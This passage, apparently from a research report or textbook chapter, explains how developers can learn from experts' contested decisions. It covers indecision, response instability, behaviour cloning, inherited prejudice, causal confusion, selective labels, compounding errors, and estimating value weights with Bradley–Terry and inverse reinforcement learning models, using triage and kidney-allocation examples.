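Forcing a choice can also make a trivial preference look strong. McElfresh and colleagues report that when people had to choose which of two patients would get a kidney, and the only difference was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker. But most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. An algorithm trained on the forced answers would learn a firm rule from a difference that most people didn't want to use. Repeating the question might not expose the mistake, because people could break the tie the same way every time.

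In a second study, with 132 people in each group and 40 comparisons per person, the researchers tested several explanations of indecision. The simplest is that people flip a coin when the patients are close. If *d* is the difference between the scores that a person gives the two patients, and *λ* is that person's tendency to be undecided, then

P(coin flip) = *e*^*λ* / (*e*^*λ* + *e*^*d* + *e*^−*d*)

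With *λ* = 1, the probability that a person flips a coin is 58% when the patients' scores are equal and 27% when they differ by 2. In other versions of the model, people flip a coin when both patients seem deserving, when neither does, or when neither is better in every respect.

No version fitted everyone. Among the 106 people who flipped at least once, closeness gave the best predictions for 27% and "both deserving" for 21%. The version based on conflicting features was best for nobody, though it is strict, since it requires one patient to win on every feature. A neural network was best for 28%, but it doesn't explain why people are undecided.

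A developer could therefore offer two answers, "equally good" and "can't decide", instead of one coin. Flanigan and Si found in simulations that such reports can considerably reduce the number of questions needed, even when people can't say which kind of indecision they mean. (*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offers the coin flip to language models too.)

### Recording reasons

Two medics can make the same choice for different reasons. Hall treats the thief first because of his injuries, and a colleague might do so because the thief is nearer. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) distinguishes agreement on choices from agreement on reasons by recording people's moral reasons alongside their final judgements. The difference matters for an algorithm because the two medics might choose differently if the thief were further away.

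Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee and explained their choices between kidney patients. Researchers often model such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = Σ *w*ₖ(*A*ₖ − *B*ₖ)

where *A*ₖ and *B*ₖ are the patients' values on feature *k*, and *w*ₖ is its weight. In this form, having four children instead of three counts exactly as much as having one instead of none. One participant rejected that explicitly. To this person what mattered was whether a patient had dependents at all, because the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent.

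Half the participants used thresholds or other transformations of this kind. Some treated a difference of two years on the waiting list as too small to matter. Others ranked the features and looked at the second only if the patients were close on the first, or counted dependents only when the patient was young. A few added up points, which is closer to the model's assumptions. A developer can build many of these rules into a more flexible model, but has to know about them first, and they are hard to infer from a list of choices.

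Explaining a choice sometimes changed it. Four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One of them had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgements.

The reasons people give for their choices can also be wrong. Most participants thought weighing features best described how they decided, but they couldn't give precise weights. In a later survey, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), people whose choices depended on very few features reported that more features were important. Stated reasons are therefore best treated as evidence to check against the choices.

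### How often people change their answers

Response instability is how often one person answers the same question differently on different occasions. The later survey in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured it on a larger scale, among members of the public rather than clinicians. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, and 132 completed all five.

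Each session took about 22 minutes and contained 60 choices, each between two invented kidney patients. Eight features described each patient, including years of life gained, child dependents, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features shuffled and the patients' positions swapped to stop people from recognising the repeats. Sessions were 45 hours apart on average.

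Participants departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. These rates reflect more inconsistency than they appear to, because a person's usual answer is defined as whichever one they gave more often. Someone who saw a case six times and flipped a coin each time would depart from their usual answer only about 34% of the time on average.

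Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the instability, which was higher among people who used more features and somewhat higher among those who took longer to answer. Boerstler and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier, smaller study. People departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time on three controversial cases, but almost never on three easy ones. On the controversial cases, their unusual answers took longer than their usual ones.

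Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions agreed less as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some mismatch is inevitable when each model is fitted to only 60 answers. To estimate how much, Boerstler and colleagues used one fixed rule to answer all the questions in their study and fitted models to those answers. These models agreed on 89% of pairs, while models of a real person's different sessions agreed on 80%. Even a perfectly consistent person would therefore have shown roughly half of the apparent drift.

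Splitting the 404 participants at the median on both measures gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted model | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features with similar weights |
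| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their weights considerably |

The researchers then trained algorithms to predict the choices. When each person had a separate neural network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first. With a single language model (the old GPT-2) trained on everyone's answers, the gap was only 5 points, but the model made more errors than the separate networks in every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because if a person departs from the usual answer to a case 20% of the time, no algorithm that sees only the case can predict more than 80% of their answers.

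The last group also showed a sign of real change. Models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors as the time since training increased. For the second session, the increase in errors was not quite statistically significant.

Medics and transplant surgeons may not change their answers at the same rate as the study's participants. They have experience of such decisions and may have settled policies, which could make them more consistent. But they may also consider more features, which was associated with less stability in this study. The study also covered only days, and views may change more over a career.

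### Better judgement or fatigue

The people who narrowed their attention to fewer features may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about after seeing a hundred patients. An algorithm should follow their earlier answers in the first case and their later ones in the second, but their choices would look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of learning from choices alone.

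Repeating questions at different times can help distinguish fatigue from a considered change in an expert's judgement. Fatigue should build up during a session and fade with rest, so a tired expert should return to their old pattern of answers at the start of the next session, whereas a considered change should persist. Boredom with the whole study could also cause a lasting change, which is one reason to keep sessions short.

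Another option is to discard inconsistent people. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of the kind that companies use to train chatbots. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that some answers express no preference at all, which is a good reason to leave those answers out. But in judgements about kidney patients, the inconsistent people tended to consider more features, so removing them would tilt an algorithm towards people who base their decisions on one or two.

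A developer working with a panel of medics could hold at least three sessions several days apart and repeat a few hard cases in each, changing the order of the details every time. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend rewording some of the repeated questions, because an answer that changes with the wording may reflect the question more than the person's values. The medics should give a short reason for each hard case when they decide it, before they forget or revise it.

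After the last session, the developer can show Hall any two conflicting answers and ask which one stands. The question has to be neutral, because telling people what they value can change their choices. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues gave people random assessments of their morality and said that these came from an AI or from expert psychologists. People told that they would care more about life expectancy then favoured patients with longer life expectancies, and the effect was stronger when the assessments were attributed to psychologists. A developer who remarks that Hall "usually puts injury first" could produce the consistency that the interview was meant to test. If Hall still can't say which answer stands, the developer should record the case as undecided instead of keeping the later answer by default.

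## Copying expert decisions: what it gains and where it fails

The most direct way for a developer to use a record of Hall's decisions is to train a program to imitate them. Each entry pairs a case with Hall's decision. The case is a list of numbers describing features such as how badly each casualty is hurt, how far away each one is and whether either started the fight. The developer picks a family of possible programs, and a training procedure searches it for the one whose decisions best match Hall's. The developer then tests that program on other cases Hall decided, which were not used in training. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the labels are Hall's choices and may be wrong. Robotics researchers call it behaviour cloning.

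Algorithms that copy the decisions of fallible experts have often outperformed those experts, which is the best argument for imitation.

### Why a model can beat its judge

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses. For each psychologist, he found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

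For 86% of the psychologists, the weighted-sum model matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist's own ratings did. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted each model to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% of the models still did better than the psychologists they copied.

A weighted sum has no occasion noise, because it always gives identical patients the same rating. But it also misses any real pattern that a weighted sum can't express, such as a high score that matters only when another score is low. Goldberg used this equation to compare the two effects:

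judge's accuracy = *GR*ₑ*R*ₛ + *C*√(1 − *R*ₑ²)√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings, *R*ₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and *G* is the correlation between those two sums. *C* measures how insightful the psychologist's departures from the formula were. The model's accuracy is *GR*ₑ.

On average, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The model's accuracy was therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The typical psychologist lost about 0.07 of this by departing from the formula and regained less than 0.05 through insightful departures.

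Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. Modelling that average didn't improve it, presumably because the averaging had already removed most of the chance error. But averaging requires all 29 psychologists to assess every patient, whereas building a model requires only one psychologist for a limited time.

The models might have outperformed the judges because they captured each judge's expertise, or because any sensible rule does well if applied consistently. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* tested these explanations by adding models with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each score counted. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome in five studies.

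| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

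Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than either, so most of the gain came from consistency. The experts contributed their knowledge of which scores to look at and whether each should count positively or negatively.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models outperform the experts they copy. In that study, 43 bank loan officers used financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of them 72%. Several of the ratios were highly skewed, and when Goldberg rescaled them before fitting the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. Whether a model outperforms the expert it copies can therefore depend on how the developer codes the cases.

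These results are less encouraging for contested decisions, because Hall and Price disagree about the very weights that hardly affected the predictions. Suppose Hall counts injury twice as heavily as blamelessness and Price does the opposite. If the two considerations are unrelated, the medics' scores for casualties have a high correlation, 0.80. But if the scores follow a bell curve, Hall and Price still order about one pair of casualties in five differently. If the worst injured are often the ones to blame, giving injury and blamelessness a correlation of −0.5, the medics disagree on one pair in three. A model with roughly the right weights may therefore predict grades well and still represent the wrong medic's priorities.

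### Why a model can beat all its teachers

A program that learns from many experts can also benefit from the way their errors cancel. Suppose five judges decide independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

So the majority is right about 84% of the time, although no judge does better than 70%.

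In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in chess. They trained language models on the moves of human games, without the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two played at a rating of around 1500. The third played no better than the players whose games it was trained on.

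The improvement depended on how the model picked its moves. Training gives it a probability for each move, roughly the share of players who would make it. If the model picks moves at random with those probabilities, it plays like a randomly chosen player. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the problem, such a model can't beat the best player it learned from, because its expected score is an average of those players' scores. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the model favour likely moves more strongly. Near zero, it almost always plays the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of their blunders. In games by the model capped at 1000, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average,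 and by more than 5 in some positions.

The model capped at 1500 probably failed because the players it learned from were too alike. In common positions, the variety of moves fell as the rating cap rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes them in the same way.

A model that copies many experts can be much more accurate than any of them if their errors vary enough. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and was wrong about the rest. The model answered over 80% of the questions correctly because experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the wrong answers varied.

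### What the gain assumes

Real experts often went to the same schools and read the same textbooks, so they make some of the same mistakes. Suppose that in 20% of cases a misleading symptom fools all five judges, and that in the other 80% each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 79% of the time. Adding more judges can't raise that above 80%, whereas it could approach 100% if their errors were independent.

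Abreu and colleagues describe another way a program can outperform the people it copies, even when non-experts share misconceptions. Each expert must contribute a larger share of the recorded decisions on topics they know well. Hospitals partly meet this condition when they refer patients to specialists. If burns specialists treat most serious burns, a program that copies the record will mostly copy them on those cases. But junior doctors may handle most night-time emergencies, and the program would then mostly copy juniors on those.

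All these gains also presuppose a right answer. Chess games have winners, and Goldberg's patients had diagnoses. When Hall treats the thief first and Price doesn't, neither choice is a random error that the other could cancel. If 60% of medics agree with Hall, a program at near-zero temperature will always treat the thief first. At the ordinary temperature, it will do so in six out of ten such cases, chosen by chance, which reproduces the split but is no medic's policy. (How to combine experts who hold different values is a separate problem.)

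Part of Goldberg's argument still applies to a single expert. Hall has no correct answer to match, but may have a settled policy and sometimes depart from it when tired. A model of Hall could follow that policy more faithfully than Hall does. A developer can test this by giving Hall the same cases twice and fitting the model to other cases. If Hall departs from the policy at random 15% of the time, the two sets of answers will agree on about 75% of cases (0.85² + 0.15²), while a perfect model of the policy would agree with the second set on 85%. If the model predicts Hall's second answers better than Hall's first answers do, it has removed some of Hall's random error.

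This doesn't show that the policy is a good one. A consistent copy applies a bad policy more reliably than a tired human would.

### Inherited prejudice

In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School in London wanted to save its staff the work of choosing which applicants to interview. It also hoped that a program would remove inconsistencies, which is Goldberg's argument for models. Dr Franglen analysed how his colleagues made these choices and wrote a program to do the same. He adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

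The program gave women and people with non-European names a lower chance of an interview, regardless of their academic record. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, reported this to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in a medical journal editorial, *A Blot on the Profession*, that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. They also stressed that the program had only reproduced the panel's existing bias.

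Measuring agreement with the panel is nearly useless for detecting this failure. Suppose a fair program selected for interviews 60 people whom the panel had wrongly rejected, in place of 60 whom the panel had chosen. It would differ from the panel on 120 of the 2,000 applicants, or 6%, and anyone who judged the programs by agreement alone would prefer the prejudiced program.

The developer can get more telling evidence by changing one detail of an application, such as the surname from English to Pakistani or the sex from male to female, and comparing the scores. If the scores differ, the program is using that detail. But deleting such details may not be enough, because a program can often infer them from others, as this one inferred race. The developer also has to check the results for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to it. The commission therefore recommended that the application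 form ask about racial origin. It also said that all staff involved in selection should know what such a program contains. Many at St George's did not know, and those who did failed to report the bias.

The school accepted the findings and revised its admissions procedures, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *St George's Medical School*. It also offered places to three people it had previously turned down. Neither replacing the program with a human panel nor copying a different school would have removed the prejudice. St George's already admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, which followed 6,901 people who applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990, found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, after allowing for qualifications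 and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests selectors were reacting to the names.

A prejudice that every expert shares causes no disagreement, so even a thorough study of why the experts disagree can miss it. So someone has to decide which considerations are unacceptable before an algorithm copies the experts' decisions.

### Missing information and misleading clues

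Experts act on things that nobody records. A medic may treat a casualty first because of a rasping breath, while the record contains only injuries, pulse and treatments. A program trained on that record can't learn about the breath. If the medic usually gives such casualties an oxygen mask, the program may instead learn that people with masks should come first. It will match the medic's past decisions well, but in use it will pass over casualties who have trouble breathing and have not yet received a mask.

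de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this kind of mistake with a program that learns to drive from a human driver's recordings. The camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking almost perfectly. On the road the program has to brake before the light can come on, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians. A program that can't see the dashboard drives better.

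Because the problem arises from an extra clue, collecting more data about each case can make it worse. De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the program's input in video games and simulated control tasks. Programs with this input needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the program with the extra input was better at predicting expert moves it had not been trained on, but it played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic simulated city. A program given the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one without it, but had about twice as many collisions.

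In one common form of the mistake, the program repeats whatever the expert did a moment ago. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets the previous action directly, without any live trials. Developers can do this because they know in advance which clue is misleading, but they won't know this for most medical records.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the symptom of relying on a misleading clue as low error on recorded cases but poor performance in use. Testing on held-back cases can't reveal the problem, because the clue works there too. The developer therefore needs another way to find it before the algorithm is used on patients.

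de Haan and colleagues propose training a single network that can run with any subset of the recorded details switched off. With *n* details there are 2ⁿ subsets, or 1,024 for ten details. The developer finds situations in which these versions disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. The expert's answers then show which version relies on the right details. An alternative is to run the versions and keep those that score best, but this requires a score, which a contested decision lacks. For triage, then, it makes more sense to ask the expert. The developer could show Hall the same casualty with and without a mask, and if Hall's choice stays the same, the program should ignore masks.

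Such questions identify misleading clues but can't add clues that are missing from the data. If rasping breath is never recorded, every version is wrong. The developer has to learn from Hall that it matters, then record it.

### Outcomes for only one of the options

Developers can't always correct an expert's mistakes by checking how past decisions turned out, because the decision often determines which outcome anyone can see. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial and stay out of trouble only if the judge releases the defendant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their colleagues with formalising this as the selective labels problem.

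Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them (20%) fail, meaning they miss court or commit a crime. A program would also release 700, made up of 600 people the judge released, 100 of whom failed, and 100 people the judge jailed. Nobody knows how many of the jailed 100 would have failed if released, so the program's failure rate could be anywhere from 14% (100 of 700) to 29% (200 of 700). We therefore can't tell from the record whether the program is better or worse than the judge.

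If the developer assumes that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files, the program may look safer than it is. The judge may have jailed them because of something missing from the files, such as a threat made in court.

When cases are assigned to judges by chance, lenient judges provide some of the missing outcomes because they release people whom stricter judges would have jailed. Chan and colleagues used the same kind of assignment to compare radiologists. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* instead uses the cases that experts decide consistently. If nearly every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, the developer can treat their agreement as evidence in place of the missing outcome. This is reasonable when the experts are competent, but it helps least with the decisions on which they disagree.

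In triage, a medic who treats the thief first never learns how the thief would have fared if treated second. Even with complete data on outcomes, a program trained to predict reoffending or survival would leave out some of what decision-makers care about. A judge may care about the kind of crime a defendant might commit as well as whether one occurs, and Price cares who started the fight.

### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

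A medic at a mass-casualty event makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. A program that wastes its only tourniquet on the third casualty has none for the fourth. If Hall never ran out that early, the program has no example from Hall to copy. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from anything Hall did.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show how quickly mistakes can add up when a program copies an expert. Let *T* be the number of decisions in a row and *ε* the probability that the program makes a mistake in a situation the expert would have reached. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, the program would make *Tε* mistakes on average. If one mistake can cause errors at all the remaining steps, the expected number can be as high as *T*²*ε*, because each of the *T*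 steps has a probability *ε* of starting a run of errors, and that run can last for up to *T* steps.

For 20 decisions and an error rate of 1%, *Tε* is 0.2 and *T*²*ε*, the upper limit, is 4. If every decision after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 2 mistakes, because the first mistake often comes late. That is still ten times as many as a test on separate cases would suggest. A program with this problem does well on single decisions but gets worse as a scenario continues, so the developer needs to test it on whole scenarios.

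One remedy is DAgger, a method that *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced. The developer runs the program and records the situations it reaches, the expert says what to do in each, and the developer retrains the program with these answers added to the training data. After several rounds, the data include situations that the program's own mistakes lead to, and the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². A triage program would have to make its early mistakes in simulation. Hall would also have to say what to do after mistakes that Hall would never have made, and those answers may be less settled than the rest.

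Copying expert decisions works best when mistakes can be corrected. If an expert could take over after a wrong action and prevent most of the harm, a program that has learned how to recover can do the same. That ability doesn't help when the first wrong decision kills the patient.

More recently, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain copying can sometimes avoid the quadratic penalty. Three conditions matter most:

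- The family of programs has to include one that behaves exactly as the expert does.
- The program has to use the same learned rule at every step, instead of a separate rule for the first decision, the second and so on.
- The expert has to be deterministic, which means always doing the same thing in the same situation.

The training procedure also has to score programs by logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to what the expert did. This penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Counting mistakes doesn't give the same guarantee. Under these conditions, a task twice as long needs about twice as many recorded runs for the same total loss, whereas the older analysis implied four times as many. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks, once the researchers adjusted the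 scores for length.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, questioning the expert during training can't improve on this kind of copying. They expect questioning the expert to help often in practice, for reasons the theory doesn't yet capture.

Medics won't meet the third condition if they resemble the participants in the kidney survey, who sometimes changed their answers when a case was repeated. Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic penalty can be unavoidable when experts are inconsistent, although it disappears if mistakes are recoverable in a sense similar to the one above. A developer whose algorithm copies a medic over a long scenario should therefore plan for compounding errors unless tests on whole scenarios show otherwise.

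### Unfamiliar cases

A program can end up in a situation outside the record through mistakes or because it meets a new kind of casualty. If the worse injured casualty was also the nearer one in every case on Hall's record, a program that picks the worse injured and a program that picks the nearer will both match the record, but they will choose differently when the worse injured casualty is further away. More cases of the old kind wouldn't help distinguish the two programs, because both would match those as well.

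Programs sometimes handle unfamiliar cases correctly. Most chess positions after about the fifteenth move are new, and Zhang and colleagues' models still played reasonable moves in them, apparently because they had learned what similar positions have in common. Abreu and colleagues examine questions that no single expert could answer. If one expert knows who a woman's employer is and another knows where that employer was born, a model that learns from both may be able to say where the woman's employer was born. This requires the experts' knowledge to fit into a common structure that is easier for the model to learn than a list of separate answers.

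Facts fit together in this way because they describe the same world, but values may not fit together. Hall's refusal to penalise a thief doesn't imply that Hall would treat a drunk driver the same way, and combining that refusal with Price's views on drunk drivers might produce a rule that both medics reject.

A developer can look for problems by training several programs that match the record about equally well but rely on different details. If the programs rank a new casualty differently, the record doesn't determine the answer, and someone should ask Hall. If they agree, that is weaker evidence that the record does determine it, because they may all be missing the same consideration. For example, if Hall has never treated a child, none of the programs can have learned whether Hall gives children priority, and all of them might confidently rank the first child as a small adult. Hall can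 say what to do about that child, but the answer alone won't show whether the child's age, size or chance of survival mattered.

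## Inferring the values behind the choices

Value learning estimates how much each factor mattered to Hall, so that an algorithm can apply the same weights to casualties unlike those on record, such as a child. Most of this work starts from the Bradley–Terry model, also called the logit model.

### From weights to probabilities

In this model, ln[P(A)/P(B)], called the log-odds of choosing casualty A over casualty B, equals the difference, *d*, between their weighted scores. The probability is therefore

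P(A) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*)

Suppose a medic gives a weight of 0.5 to every ten percentage points that treatment adds to a casualty's chance of survival, and a weight of 1.0 to belonging to the medic's own unit. Casualty A is from the unit but would gain ten points less than casualty B, who is not. The log-odds of choosing A are −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, so the medic chooses A 62% of the time. A medic who gave no weight to unit membership would have log-odds of −0.5 and choose A 38% of the time.

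The ratio of the weights shows how the medic trades one consideration against the other. Here, belonging to the unit is worth as much as 20 points of survival. If both weights were half as large, the trade-off would be the same, but the medic would choose A only 56% of the time. The overall size of the weights therefore measures how consistently the medic chooses. A developer comparing Hall's values with Price's should use the ratios, because otherwise a medic who is less consistent when tired will appear to care less about everything.

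*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, describes two explanations for why the medic sometimes chooses B. Economists usually assume that the medic always picks the option with the higher score, but that the score includes things an observer can't see, such as a rasping breath. Machine-learning researchers usually build the randomness into the decision rule. Both approaches lead to the same formula, so a good fit can't show whether the medic's unexpected choices were lapses or sound responses to something nobody recorded.

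### Estimating the weights

Developers usually estimate weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The same method works for a medic, a physician or a language model. Suppose Price compares 15 pairs of casualties who differ only in that one belongs to Price's unit, and picks the comrade 11 times. If the weight were 0, each answer would have a probability of one half. The maximum likelihood estimate is ln(11/4), or about 1.01, which makes the 15 answers more than five times as probable as a weight of 0 does.

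This estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is √(1/11 + 1/4), or 0.58, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 2.2. Price might ignore the unit or favour comrades 90% of the time. With 150 answers in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 0.65 and 1.37. Each extra feature adds another weight to estimate.

If Price picked the comrade all 15 times, no finite weight would be best, because a larger one would always fit slightly better. Developers usually deal with this by penalising large weights, but the estimated weight then depends partly on the penalty they choose.

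### From a public survey to a kidney exchange

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the model to turn public judgements into priorities for a kidney exchange. These exchanges help patients whose willing donor has an incompatible kidney. Two such patients can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient, and longer cycles are possible. An algorithm looks for the combination of swaps that produces the most transplants, and sometimes several combinations tie.

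The researchers first asked 100 people which features a kidney policy should consider. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared every possible pair from a set of eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission.

Freedman and colleagues estimated the patients' scores in two ways. One gave each patient a separate score, and the other built the scores from three weights, which work out at about −2.4 for being 70, −2.0 for heavy drinking and −1.2 for cancer. The table shows *e* raised to each patient's total, relative to the most popular patient. (The published table appears to list the second set of scores in the wrong rows. The order here is the one in which the weights add up.)

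| Patient | Separate score | Score from three weights |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

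A separate score of 0.236 means people would choose the first patient over the second 1/(1 + 0.236), or 81%, of the time. It doesn't mean they think saving the first patient is four times as important, because a slight preference that everyone shares would also produce a very lopsided vote.

Partly for this reason, the researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the highest-scoring combination that reaches that number. In 20 simulations of five years each, the original and modified algorithms both found matches for about 62% of patients. The original matched all eight types of patient at about the same rate, but the modified one matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all the change was among patient-donor pairs with hard-to-match blood types, where the patient had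 type O or the donor had type AB.

The researchers then replaced the scores with almost equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the matches hardly changed. So the survey's ranking of the patients mattered more than its exact weights for breaking ties, which is reassuring because a ranking is easier to estimate. But the exact weights would matter to an algorithm that could choose one young patient over two older ones, and the participants never made such comparisons. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, which they think should consult doctors, patients and donors.

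### Decisions in sequence

A medic with only one tourniquet has to consider the next casualty as well as the present one. Suppose using it now would add 20 points to this casualty's chance of survival, but the medic thinks there is an even chance that another casualty will soon arrive and that it would add 60 points to theirs. Keeping it has an expected gain of 30 points. At 0.5 per ten points, using it scores 1.0 and keeping it scores 1.5, so the medic keeps it 62% of the time. An observer who considered only the present casualty might conclude that the medic didn't care about that person.

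Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this mistake by scoring each action on its consequences as well as its immediate value, or reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with known rewards and looks for good behaviour, while the inverse version starts with behaviour and looks for the rewards. The score of action *a* in situation *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* Σ *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

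Here *r* is the reward, *p* is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next, *V* is the value of being in that situation, and *β* is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The developer guesses the weights in *r*, calculates *Q*, uses the logit formula to find how probable the recorded actions are, adjusts the weights and repeats. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used Google Maps data on 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

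The developer also needs to know what the medic expected. If the medic put the chance of a worse casualty at 20% instead of 50%, keeping the tourniquet would have an expected gain of only 12 points, and the medic would keep it 40% of the time. A developer who assumed 50% would infer the wrong values from those choices.

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) studied clinicians' decisions about whether to order brain scans for 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They set the rewards themselves, instead of inferring them as is usual, and estimated how the clinicians' behaviour departed from the ideal. Ordering a scan subtracted 1 point, and becoming more than 90% certain of a patient's condition added 2.5. They estimated, among other things, the clinicians' optimism, meaning how far they acted on too favourable a view of how the disease and the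 tests work. On a scale where 0 is neutral, optimism was 0.26 for all patients, but below 0.002 for women, for people over 75 and for carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of dementia. Jarrett and colleagues note that this caution fits medical knowledge about who is at risk. However, the estimates depend on the chosen rewards, so a clinician who values certainty differently could look biased.

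### Several experts with different goals

If Hall and Price have different values, one set of weights fitted to both may describe neither. The developer can instead sort the experts into groups while estimating each group's weights. The developer starts with a guess at each group's weights, calculates how likely each expert is to belong to each group, re-estimates the weights using those probabilities, and repeats until the weights barely change.

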